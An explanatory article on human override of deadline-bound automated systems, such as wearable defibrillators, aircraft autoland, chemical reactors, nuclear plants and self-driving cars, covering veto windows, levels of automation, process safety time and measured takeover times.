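# Human override of automated systems that act on a deadline

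## What is a human override, and when is it meaningful?

A human override is a command by which a person stops, changes or replaces an action that an automated system has chosen. People may need to override AI agents and the automated systems in aircraft, cars, chemical plants, stock exchanges and weapons. Many of these systems must act by a certain moment to be effective, so people have only until then to step in, which may be half a minute or two seconds.

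A wearable defibrillator is a simple example. It is a vest for people at risk of sudden cardiac arrest, with electrodes that read the heart's rhythm and can send a shock through the chest. A brochure for physicians from ZOLL, which makes a vest called the LifeVest, describes a typical sequence. When the vest detects a dangerous rhythm, it starts to vibrate. A siren sounds and grows louder, and a recorded voice warns the wearer of a possible shock. The electrodes release a gel, the voice tells bystanders not to touch the wearer, and the vest delivers the shock. The sequence takes 25 to 60 seconds, according to ZOLL's poster for ambulance crews. The wearer can silence the alarms and prevent the shock by holding down two buttons at any time in the sequence, according to the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2015) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approved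 the vest. If the wearer lets go, the alarms continue.

If the wearer does nothing, the shock goes ahead. This default suits cardiac arrest because a person having one passes out within seconds and cannot hold down a button, so a wearer who doesn't answer probably needs the shock.

The buttons also make up for a detector that is often wrong. In *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024) counted 3,019 false alarms in the records of 134 patients at a Berlin hospital, nearly all caused by noise in the signal. Patients ended 61 percent of these alarms by pressing a button, the rest stopped by themselves, and no patient received a mistaken shock. Some of the alarms that patients silenced would presumably have stopped anyway, so the figure overstates the buttons' effect. But patients do get hurt when nobody presses the buttons. FDA lists three mistaken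 shocks to young patients, two of which followed signal noise that the patient had not responded to.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this division of work supervisory control. A person sets the goal and the limits, watches, and steps in now and then. A controller, the automated part that decides on actions and carries them out, does the measuring and correcting in between. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, gave the idea much of its present form. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. Over a slow link, an operator who tries to steer a robot arm directly is always correcting a position that the arm has already left. If a controller on board does the measuring and correcting, the operator can send an instruction and wait for the vehicle to carry it out and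 report back.

An automated controller may correct itself many times a second, while its human supervisor checks it every few minutes. An override is an instruction from the supervisor to the controller, and it helps only if it arrives while the controller can still act on it.

Stopping the machine is the simplest override but not the only one. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes trading control, where either the person or the computer is in charge at any time, from sharing it, where both work on the same task at once. In some aircraft, if the autopilot's manoeuvre seems unsatisfactory, the pilot can add force to the controls while the autopilot flies.

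### From alert to deadline

A deadline is the moment by which an action must be complete to prevent a harm or loss. Real-time computing classifies deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. Missing a hard deadline causes the harm, as when a car brakes too late and hits an obstacle. Missing a firm deadline makes the result worthless but does no further damage, as when a bid arrives after an auction has closed. After a soft deadline, the result loses value gradually. The deadline for defibrillation is soft at first, since a shock after two minutes is worse than a shock after one but far better than none, and it eventually becomes hard.

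Several other moments lie between the alert and the deadline. In order of time, with the vest as the example, they are:

| Moment or period | Meaning | In the vest |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The controller announces an action | The vibration starts |
| Veto window | The period in which a person may stop the announced action before it starts | The 25 to 60 seconds of alarms |
| Cutoff | The moment after which the controller's program refuses an override | The end of the alarm sequence |
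| Commit point | The controller issues the command that starts the action | The command to discharge |
| Point of no return | The moment after which no command can change the physical outcome | Current flows through the chest |
| Deadline | The action must be complete | The last moment at which a shock can still save the patient |

If no human answer arrives in time, the controller carries out its default action, which for the vest is the shock.

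In the vest, the cutoff, the commit point and the point of no return come at almost the same moment. In other machines they are further apart. On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the plane's Garmin emergency system, which can descend and land without a pilot, engaged automatically. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes one of the system's automatic radio calls, which gave 19 minutes to landing. A pilot can switch the system off after it engages, so the crew still had many minutes to change the outcome after the commit point had passed.

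A late override is one that reaches the controller after the cutoff, and it may still be early enough to matter. For example, some stock exchanges stop accepting cancellations a few minutes before the closing auction, although their computers could delete an order until the auction runs. Between the cutoff and the point of no return, only a rule blocks the override, and a different rule could allow it. After that point, a person can at most limit the damage, whatever the rule.

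Exchanges have their rule because a trader could otherwise place large orders to move the expected price and withdraw them at the last second. A good-faith override, by contrast, comes from an authorised person who sincerely tries to prevent harm or correct an error, and who is not trying to game the rules. Sincerity alone isn't enough. A relative who held down the vest's buttons for an unconscious patient would be sincere, but would block the shock that the patient needs.

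### Levels of automation

Designs differ in how much say the person has before the action starts. They are usually compared on a ten-step scale that originated with Sheridan and Verplank and was simplified by Sheridan in 1992. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) includes an extra step, 6.5.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does all the work |
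| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it chooses to |
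| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

A level 5 system acts only if a person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless a person objects. The defibrillator vest belongs at level 6, so it delivers the shock unless the patient objects. At level 5, it would wait for approval from a patient who may be unconscious. When nobody answers, a level 5 system can fail by withholding an action that was right, and a level 6 system can fail by carrying out one that was wrong.

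Airbus chose level 6 for the loss of cabin pressure. The A350-1000 alerts its crew and begins an emergency descent if nobody reacts within 15 seconds (Airbus, 2018). In an early outline of the design reported by FlightGlobal, the crew could cancel the warning or take control during the countdown. As with the vest, a lack of response is informative, because people without oxygen soon become unable to respond. Pilots can also start the automatic descent themselves, without waiting for the countdown, by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes (Airbus, *Safety Innovation #9*, 2023), so the same function can run at a lower level when the crew is alert.

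A veto window delays the action, so designers have to decide whether the delay is acceptable. The Jewel, a stick-on defibrillator with a machine-learning detector, analyses the heart rhythm for a further period after its alarm begins, then waits another 8 seconds so that the patient has enough time to put off the shock (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*, 2025). A cardiac patient can usually wait those 8 seconds safely, but a driver closing in on a braking car may not have 2 seconds to spare.

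Inagaki and colleagues work through that case using a cruise control whose ordinary braking, at 0.2 g, is too weak when the car in front suddenly brakes at 0.4 g. At level 4, the system only sounds an alert and leaves the braking to the driver. At level 6, it sounds the alert, waits 2 seconds, and then brakes at 0.4 g if the driver has not responded. At 50 km/h, the car covers nearly 28 metres in those 2 seconds. At level 7, the system brakes immediately and tells the driver some seconds later, which avoids that delay but leaves the driver wondering why the car slowed so violently. At level 6.5, it also brakes immediately, but sounds the alert at the same time.

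Inagaki, Itoh and Moray introduced the extra level in 1997 because some emergency actions cannot wait for a veto, and because a machine that acts without notice can startle or confuse the people who depend on it. The drawback is that nobody can stop the action before it starts. If the sensors mistake a shadow for a car, the driver finds out only after the brakes are on.

A single number also does not show how much of each function is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A vest wearer can veto the fourth but has no part in the others. The level also does not show how much time a person has. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4, because it only advises a climb or descent and pilots may disregard it when they are sure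 it is wrong. Yet they are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. The King Air's system, which flew the whole approach by itself, is far higher on the scale, but its crew had many minutes to think.

### What makes an override meaningful

A person can hold a veto but be unable to use it. In the debate over autonomous weapons, what such a person lacks is called "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. One definition they cite, from Boardman and Butcher (2019), requires that people be able to make informed choices within adequate timeframes. By that definition, a veto without enough time to use it is not meaningful control.

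Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more detailed test. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make the person morally responsible. How much of each is enough depends on the setting. A short deadline can weaken all four, to different degrees.

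Causal power means that the overseer can affect the system or its results, and above all the risk. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to have an effect a pseudo-option, such as a broken stop button. Engineers can test for this fault. The Jewel's deferral buttons, for example, had to survive 1,900 presses. But a working button is also a pseudo-option if it is active for only a split second, because the person may not manage to press it in time.

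Overseers have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know roughly what the system is doing, what the danger is, and what each possible intervention would lead to. A few seconds' warning may not be enough to find out. The vest avoids this problem because its wearers only have to notice that they are awake, which they can tell better than the detector can, and don't have to interpret an electrocardiogram. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a study of 781 wearers in a European registry, found that 22 of them had used the buttons to hold off shocks in 47 episodes. In 24 of those episodes, the detector had correctly identified a sustained ventricular tachycardia. No wearer in the registry died of a rhythm disturbance during the prescription period, so the vetoes did no fatal harm.

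Self-control, the third condition, holds when the person "can decide for any path of action" and follow through. Sterz and colleagues do not list time pressure as a threat to it. They describe an overseer who hits a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker. They count that as a real decision, though they concede in a footnote that others might call it a mere jolt. Their view is reasonable for a reflex that happens to be correct, but when the window is short, the person must already be alert and has no time to recover from a lapse. Sterz and colleagues do name exhaustion and dull work as threats, and both do more damage when the window is short. Good automation can also make people less alert. Inagaki and colleagues put twenty students in a driving simulator and let them get used to reliable braking alerts. When an alert was then missing, the students braked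 more slowly than they had before they had any alerts. Alarms can also wear people down. Dang and colleagues found that repeatedly stopping the device often brought on a stress-induced fast heartbeat in the Berlin patients, and a fast but harmless heartbeat was one of the things the detector misread.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A deadline affects this condition indirectly, and nobody has measured the effect in the vest. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful case pass if they think they could not explain overriding it. Someone with 5 seconds has no time to work out an explanation, so not overriding becomes safer for the overseer, whatever the effect on the people at risk. A patient hearing the tenth false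 alarm of the week may also press the button just to stop the noise.

By this test, the King Air crew had a meaningful override throughout, although they never used it. They were conscious, on oxygen and in command, with time to watch the system work. They also had reasons to leave it on: cloud, ice, mountains below, and no idea why the pressure had failed. The operator's chief executive told King Air Magazine that the system was all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not turn off only part of it. They kept it engaged and stood ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

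An override that exists only in name can leave people worse off than having no override. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to respond, and then takes the blame for a fault in the design.

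### Control beforehand and control in real time

People can also exercise control long before the alarm. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control, which people exercise when the problem has arisen or is about to. Prior control leaves time to think and consult others, but people have to guess at the circumstances. In real time, they can see the circumstances if the system passes them on, but may have no time to weigh them. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise making as many of the hard decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

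Before the patient goes home with the defibrillator vest, a physician sets the heart rates that will trigger it and the energy of the shock. The time the patient has to veto a shock is also set in advance. Dang and colleagues report that the usual setting in the Berlin group was 60 seconds for ventricular tachycardia and 25 seconds for ventricular fibrillation, the faster and deadlier rhythm. The patient's only control is to veto the shock within that time. A car that brakes at level 6.5 doesn't allow even a veto before it acts, so the only human control over the start of braking comes from whoever set its thresholds.

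Prior control can settle more when people can describe the action exactly in advance. van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that the crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship leaves more undecided. An unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat leaves the most undecided, because it classifies threats at sea, perhaps long after anyone gave the order. When the description is looser, the controller settles more at the moment of action, and more errors are left for people to catch with a real-time veto.

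## How is the last useful moment for an override worked out?

A real-time veto helps only up to a certain moment, and designers find that moment by working backwards from the harm. They estimate when the harm will come if nobody acts, then subtract everything that has to happen between a person's command and its effect:

*Last useful moment = time of harm − time the action needs to take effect − actuator delay − signal delay − safety margin*

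The actuator is the part that moves, such as a valve or a brake, and its delay is the time it takes to move. The signal delay is the time the command takes to reach the actuator, which may be milliseconds over a factory cable and seconds over a slow link to an undersea vehicle. The action itself often takes longest. For example, a car with its brakes fully on still travels many metres before it stops. The margin covers errors in the other figures.

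The time budget is what remains for the person:

*Time budget = last useful moment − time of the alert*

Before the last useful moment for an override, the person has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and operate the control. This can take from a second to many minutes, depending on the task. Pilots apply similar reasoning to speed. Above an airliner's takeoff decision speed, there may be too little runway left to stop.

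### One reactor, several last moments

In an invented example, a chemical reactor is at 150°C when its alarm sounds. The temperature is rising by 3°C a minute and the reactor becomes unsafe at 180°C, so it will reach that limit 10 minutes after the alarm. The controller is set to dump the batch into a safe tank, which takes 1 minute, including small signal and valve delays. With a safety margin of 1 minute, it has to send the dump command at minute 8, and the operator can override it until then.

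Suppose the operator would rather save the batch with emergency cooling, which needs 3 minutes to stop the rise. Cooling works only if the operator orders it by minute 7, which leaves no margin. If the operator cancels the dump and orders cooling at 7 minutes 30 seconds, the temperature reaches 180°C at minute 10 and peaks at 181.5°C half a minute later. A window that stays open until minute 8 therefore includes a minute in which it is too late to order cooling.

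Cancelling the dump can still make sense in that minute. If the operator discovers that the sensor is faulty and the batch was never overheating, the cancellation only has to reach the controller before it orders the dump.

| What the operator wants to do | Condition for success | Last useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| Try cooling, and keep the dump in reserve | The rise has visibly stopped by minute 8 | Minute 5 |
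| Use cooling instead of the dump | The rise stops before 180°C | Minute 7, with no margin |
| Cancel a dump that a faulty sensor triggered | The command arrives before the controller orders the dump | Minute 8 |
| Dump the batch by hand because the controller has failed | The batch is out before 180°C | Minute 9, with no margin |

An operator who orders cooling at minute 5 can see by minute 8 whether it has worked, and can let the dump go ahead if it hasn't. If the operator waits until minute 6, they have to cancel the dump before knowing whether the cooling has worked.

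The cutoff, the commit point and the point of no return are determined differently here. The commit point, minute 8, is calculated from the time of harm, the speed of the dump and the margin. The point of no return for the batch is when the valve opens, because a cancellation could still save the batch until then. The programmer chose the cutoff. Setting it at minute 8 for every command is simple, but then the countdown on the operator's screen shows a minute left when it is already too late for cooling. Separate cutoffs for cooling and cancelling would fit the physics better.

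### Process safety time

Chemical engineers start from a figure called process safety time. In IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, it runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does not act. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple formula:

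*Process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change*

For the invented reactor, that gives (180 − 150) ÷ 3, or 10 minutes.

The formula measures time from the alarm, whereas the standard measures it from the failure. If the reactor normally runs at 135°C and heats up at the same steady rate after a pump fails, the alarm comes 5 minutes after the failure. The process safety time is then 15 minutes by the standard's definition, but the operator, who learns of the problem from the alarm, has at most 10. A table in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, avoids the confusion by splitting the period at the moment the reading reaches the point that triggers the safety system. According to Kenexis' *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications*, engineers have often determined process safety time poorly,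 and the next edition of IEC 61511 will replace the term with "maximum event response time".

Engineers rarely know exactly when a vessel will burst. Akintoye and Harrow therefore use its design limit, such as the highest pressure at which it may operate. A sound vessel can usually take somewhat more, so this adds a margin that is not in the formula. They then check the result with a computer simulation of the plant, because real temperatures and pressures seldom change at a steady rate.

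They applied the method to the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. In one simulation, they closed the refrigerant valve of a condenser, and the temperature at a gas compressor rose from 62°C, past the alarm at 80°C, to the limit of 120°C. In another, they blocked the outlet at the top of a distillation column, and the pressure rose from 0.6 bar above atmospheric, past the alarm at 0.9 bar, to the limit of 5.3 bar. In a third, they cut off the feed and let the liquid at the bottom of the column drain away.

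All three process safety times were well below 20 to 30 minutes, the minimum response time that the industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends for an alarm that counts as a safety measure. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that alarms could not count as effective protection in these cases. The plant could still have the alarms, and a quick operator might prevent a shutdown, but the safety calculation has to assume that the operator does nothing.

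When an alarm does count, the operator's allowable response time is shorter than the process safety time, because the corrective action also takes time. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the final device as one safety function. If a valve takes 4 minutes to close, the operator has 4 minutes less to respond. Engineers work out the response time one alarm at a time. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), the standard known as ISA-18.2, covers every alarm that reaches operators through the control system. Akintoye and Harrow describe the review that such standards call rationalisation, in which a team of engineers and operators records each alarm's cause, consequence, required action and response time.

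### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators also work backwards from the harm, but they add a fixed amount of time for people to think. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, sets the last useful moment at T3, the latest time at which a safety system can start and still make the plant safe. Operators have from T1, when the control room shows that the plant needs the system, until T3.

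ONR expects a plant to stay safe for about the first 30 minutes of that period without help from its operators. When a company calculates how the plant would cope with an accident, it may assume that manual action begins 30 minutes after T1, or later if the operators would need longer to diagnose the fault. It then has to show that the operators would finish before T3. If they would not, the company normally has to automate the action or change the plant, for instance by installing a larger supply of cooling water.

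ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure did not come from timing operators, and a measured time would vary between faults and control rooms. A round number is easier to apply early in a design, and it pushes engineers towards automatic systems with enough capacity.

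Even a round number of minutes has to be counted from some starting point. ONR counts from when the operator receives the indication, while WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event that starts the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed a draft with a similar figure in 2008, one comment read, "30' or so from 'what?'" In another comment, a reviewer asked whether the figure was the minimum time an operator must have or the maximum time before safety suffered.

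ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already at the controls, can easily recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. The defibrillator vest's 25 seconds can be enough for much the same reason.

The rule also depends on what the override does. During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system early or restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off or weaken a working system while a protection signal still requires it. In the invented reactor, the operator therefore could not cancel the dump while the sensor still read high, even if the sensor was wrong. The plant would lose some good batches but would be protected against an operator who wrongly blames the sensor.

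### Time available and time required

American regulators also tried to set a fixed time, but gave up. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the effort, which began in 1978 and was also meant to decide which safety-related operator actions plants should automate. For a cost estimate in 1982, the staff assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These assumptions were rough, and the staff warned that a more detailed analysis might change the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 or even 100.

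ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets minimum intervals that a nuclear plant's design must provide before its safety analysis can rely on an operator to act. According to ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety advised in 1995 against using the standard to resolve that issue, because its technical basis was not available for review. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, on the grounds that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The society still maintains the standard, and the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time that manual actions need.

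The NRC now expects each plant to compare its own figures for the time available and the time required. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 report on fires also known as NUREG-1852, defines the time available as the period from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts. The time required covers diagnosis, fetching equipment, travelling, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. If the time required is shorter than the time available, the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can also repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

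In 2004, the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much spare time makes an action reliable. The panel worked through imagined fires step by step. In one, two workers had to protect a cooling system by pulling electrical breakers and closing a valve by hand. The panel assumed the job took 24 minutes in a practice run, then estimated how long it would take in a real fire, with delays such as water on the floor or trouble with the radios. Their estimates ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about the valve, which took 4 minutes to close in the practice run and which they expected to take 5 to 14 minutes in a fire. In a harder version of the fire, the practice time was 32 minutes and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60.

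The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the time taken in a practice run. By that measure, the 8-minute window in the invented reactor would be just long enough for a task that takes operators 4 minutes in a drill. But the factor of 2 rests on six people's judgement about a few imagined fires, and the NRC dropped the regulation the panel was advising on. NUREG-1852 presents the exercise as an illustration and does not make the factor a general rule.

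NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) accepts a margin with a clearer basis, which is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible error. If the worst such error is opening the wrong valve, the margin must give them time to notice, close it and open the right one. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than about 30 minutes, the NRC's reviewers look more closely and expect at least two methods of estimating the time. Operating crews then perform the action in a full simulator, and every crew, not just the average one, must finish within the time available with the margin to spare. The guidance also warns that the intervals in ANS-58.8 were validated on analogue controls and may not be accurate for newer control rooms.

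An estimate of the time operators need can be unreliable if the tests behind it leave out the hardest case. In 1996 the Salem 2 nuclear plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for an emergency in which operators must switch the reactor's cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank is empty. The new procedure assumed that they would have 11.3 minutes. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the plant lacked adequate evidence that this was enough in the hardest case, when a valve failed to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew tests left out the extra work it would cause. The analysis had also ignored plausible operator errors.

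### When the time of harm is uncertain

Harm is known to come at minute 10 in the invented reactor, but in a real one the heating rate is an estimate, and a small error uses up the margin. A dump ordered at minute 8 finishes at minute 9, which is soon enough only if the temperature rises by no more than 3.33°C a minute. The 1-minute margin therefore covers a heating rate up to about 11 percent higher than expected.

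If the temperature could rise by anywhere from 2.5 to 4°C a minute, harm could come as early as minute 7.5 or as late as minute 12. To be safe in the fastest case, the controller must order the dump by 6 minutes 30 seconds, even with no margin for other errors. The operator loses a minute and a half of thinking time. If the rise turns out to be 3°C a minute, the controller dumps the batch two and a half minutes earlier than it had to. Uncertainty about when harm will occur therefore leaves less time for an override and makes it more likely that someone would have wanted one.

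Runaway reactions are harder still, because heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. A common rule of thumb is that reaction rates double with every 10°C. If the reactor's heating followed that rule, starting from the same 3°C a minute, the temperature would reach 180°C after about 4.2 minutes, and the controller's dump at minute 8 would come nearly 4 minutes too late. A better model of the reaction would help more than a longer margin in a straight-line forecast, which is why Akintoye and Harrow run a simulation after using their formula.

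The margin also depends on how much harm a small timing error would do. ONR recommends testing whether a foreseeable delay would lead to a cliff edge, where the outcome suddenly becomes much worse. The reactor has one at minute 9, because a dump ordered even slightly later would fail. A smaller margin may be acceptable where the deadline is soft, as in the first minutes of a cardiac arrest.

A controller can also revise its forecast as new readings arrive. If the reactor is at 158°C at minute 2, the temperature is rising by 4°C a minute and harm will come at minute 7.5. With the same 1-minute margin, the operator's countdown drops at once from 6 minutes to 3.5. An operator who had planned to spend 5 minutes checking the sensor no longer has time. The designer could avoid this sudden drop by starting the countdown from the fastest plausible rise and lengthening it if the temperature rises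 more slowly, but the operator would then see a shorter time at first than is usually available.

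## How long do people take to intervene?

Response times vary widely between situations. A driver who is already watching the road may act in under a second, while a control-room crew facing a confusing fault may need more than half an hour. People in the same situation also differ considerably, so designers setting a time budget need to know the slowest response times as well as the average.

### Drivers taking back control

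Most measurements come from research on conditionally automated cars. Such a car drives itself on certain roads while the driver reads or watches a film, and alerts the driver to take over when it cannot handle a situation. Takeover time runs from this alert to the driver's first deliberate control input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down.

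*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreed takeover time that applies to every situation. For the overall range, it draws on *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average across all the groups in those experiments was 2.72 seconds, with group averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

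Later papers sometimes misdescribe these figures. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) presents them as the range of 520 takeovers, but each of the 520 values is the mean or median of a group. Individual drivers almost certainly varied more. The slowest value appears to come from an unusual experiment in which drivers had no reason to hurry because they were given a 60-second countdown. They took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

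Takeovers on public roads can be much faster. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from those data. But these were test vehicles with trained drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. An owner watching a film would probably be slower.

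### Why the slowest responses matter most

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, because reflexes limit how fast anyone can respond, but some people take several times as long as the rest. If the window is 10 seconds, the difference between responding in 2 seconds and 3 rarely matters, but if one driver in twenty needs 12 seconds, those drivers will miss the deadline.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose that takeover times in an invented car follow one with a median of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. The share of drivers who miss a 10-second window is then:

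*P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln 4) ÷ 0.6) = 1 − Φ(1.53) ≈ 0.06*

Here T is the takeover time, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. About 6 percent of drivers respond too late, even though the mean takeover time is 4.8 seconds, less than half the window.

| Window | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 18 percent |
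| 10 seconds | 6 percent |
| 15 seconds | 1.4 percent |
| 20 seconds | 0.4 percent |

The mean response time is a poor guide to how many drivers miss the 10-second window. If the log standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the mean would fall by less than half a second, but only about 1 percent of drivers would miss the window. If a new alert cut the median to 3 seconds but raised the log standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.8, the mean would fall to 4.1 seconds, but slightly more drivers would miss the window than before.

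The spread in this example is a little wider than in typical simulator data. Liang and colleagues list the means and standard deviations of 28 sets of takeovers from three studies. If those times are lognormal, their log standard deviations range from about 0.26 to 0.56. Drivers on real roads, in varied situations, would presumably vary more than a group doing one task in a laboratory. Takeover times also tend to vary more in conditions that slow people down. Across 397 groups, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation.

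A lognormal curve also leaves out people who never respond. If 1 percent of the drivers in the example are asleep, lengthening the window from 15 to 20 seconds reduces the share who miss the deadline from 2.4 to 1.4 percent, but no window can bring that share below 1 percent. Published averages usually exclude such people. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes the averages too low, and that accidents may come from very rare cases such as a sleeping driver. They advise against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

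### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing different experiments.

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds slower |
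| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at a task without holding a device | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each rest on only a handful of studies.

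Urgency has one of the largest effects on takeover time. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers took over in 2.07 seconds on average when they had a 3-second budget, and in 3.47 seconds when they had 11 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. A takeover time measured under one deadline therefore cannot simply be applied to another, and a designer who lengthens the deadline should expect people to use some of the extra time.

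The effect of distraction depends on what the driver is doing. A handheld device causes a long delay partly because the driver has to put it down and return their hands to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Talking on the phone may matter much less. In a simulator study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers in light traffic took over in 2.58 seconds without a conversation and 2.76 seconds with one. Dense traffic had a larger effect, raising the time without a conversation to 3.52 seconds.

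The evidence on how traffic affects takeover times is mixed, possibly because nearby cars make some situations more urgent and others more complicated. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found shorter takeover times at higher traffic volumes.

Age has had no consistent effect on how long people take, even in experiments that compared groups with average ages of 23 and 67. Older people generally have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may also drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't have to. Age may matter more when nothing is urgent. When Li and colleagues interrupted drivers who were reading, with no hazard ahead, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group took 3.61.

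Practice makes people faster, which makes most of these results harder to interpret. In 92 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the averages include drivers who had just practiced. A driver who has to take over for the first time in six months is more like a participant in the first trial.

### From first touch to effective control

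The danger of a collision can keep rising after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers in recordings of ordinary trips with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed under the driver's constant supervision. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speeds, fell lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before it. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

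This shows that the moment of takeover is too early to count as the moment the car became safe. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and brakes take time to work. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged, so a log of when the system switched off would record the intervention late.

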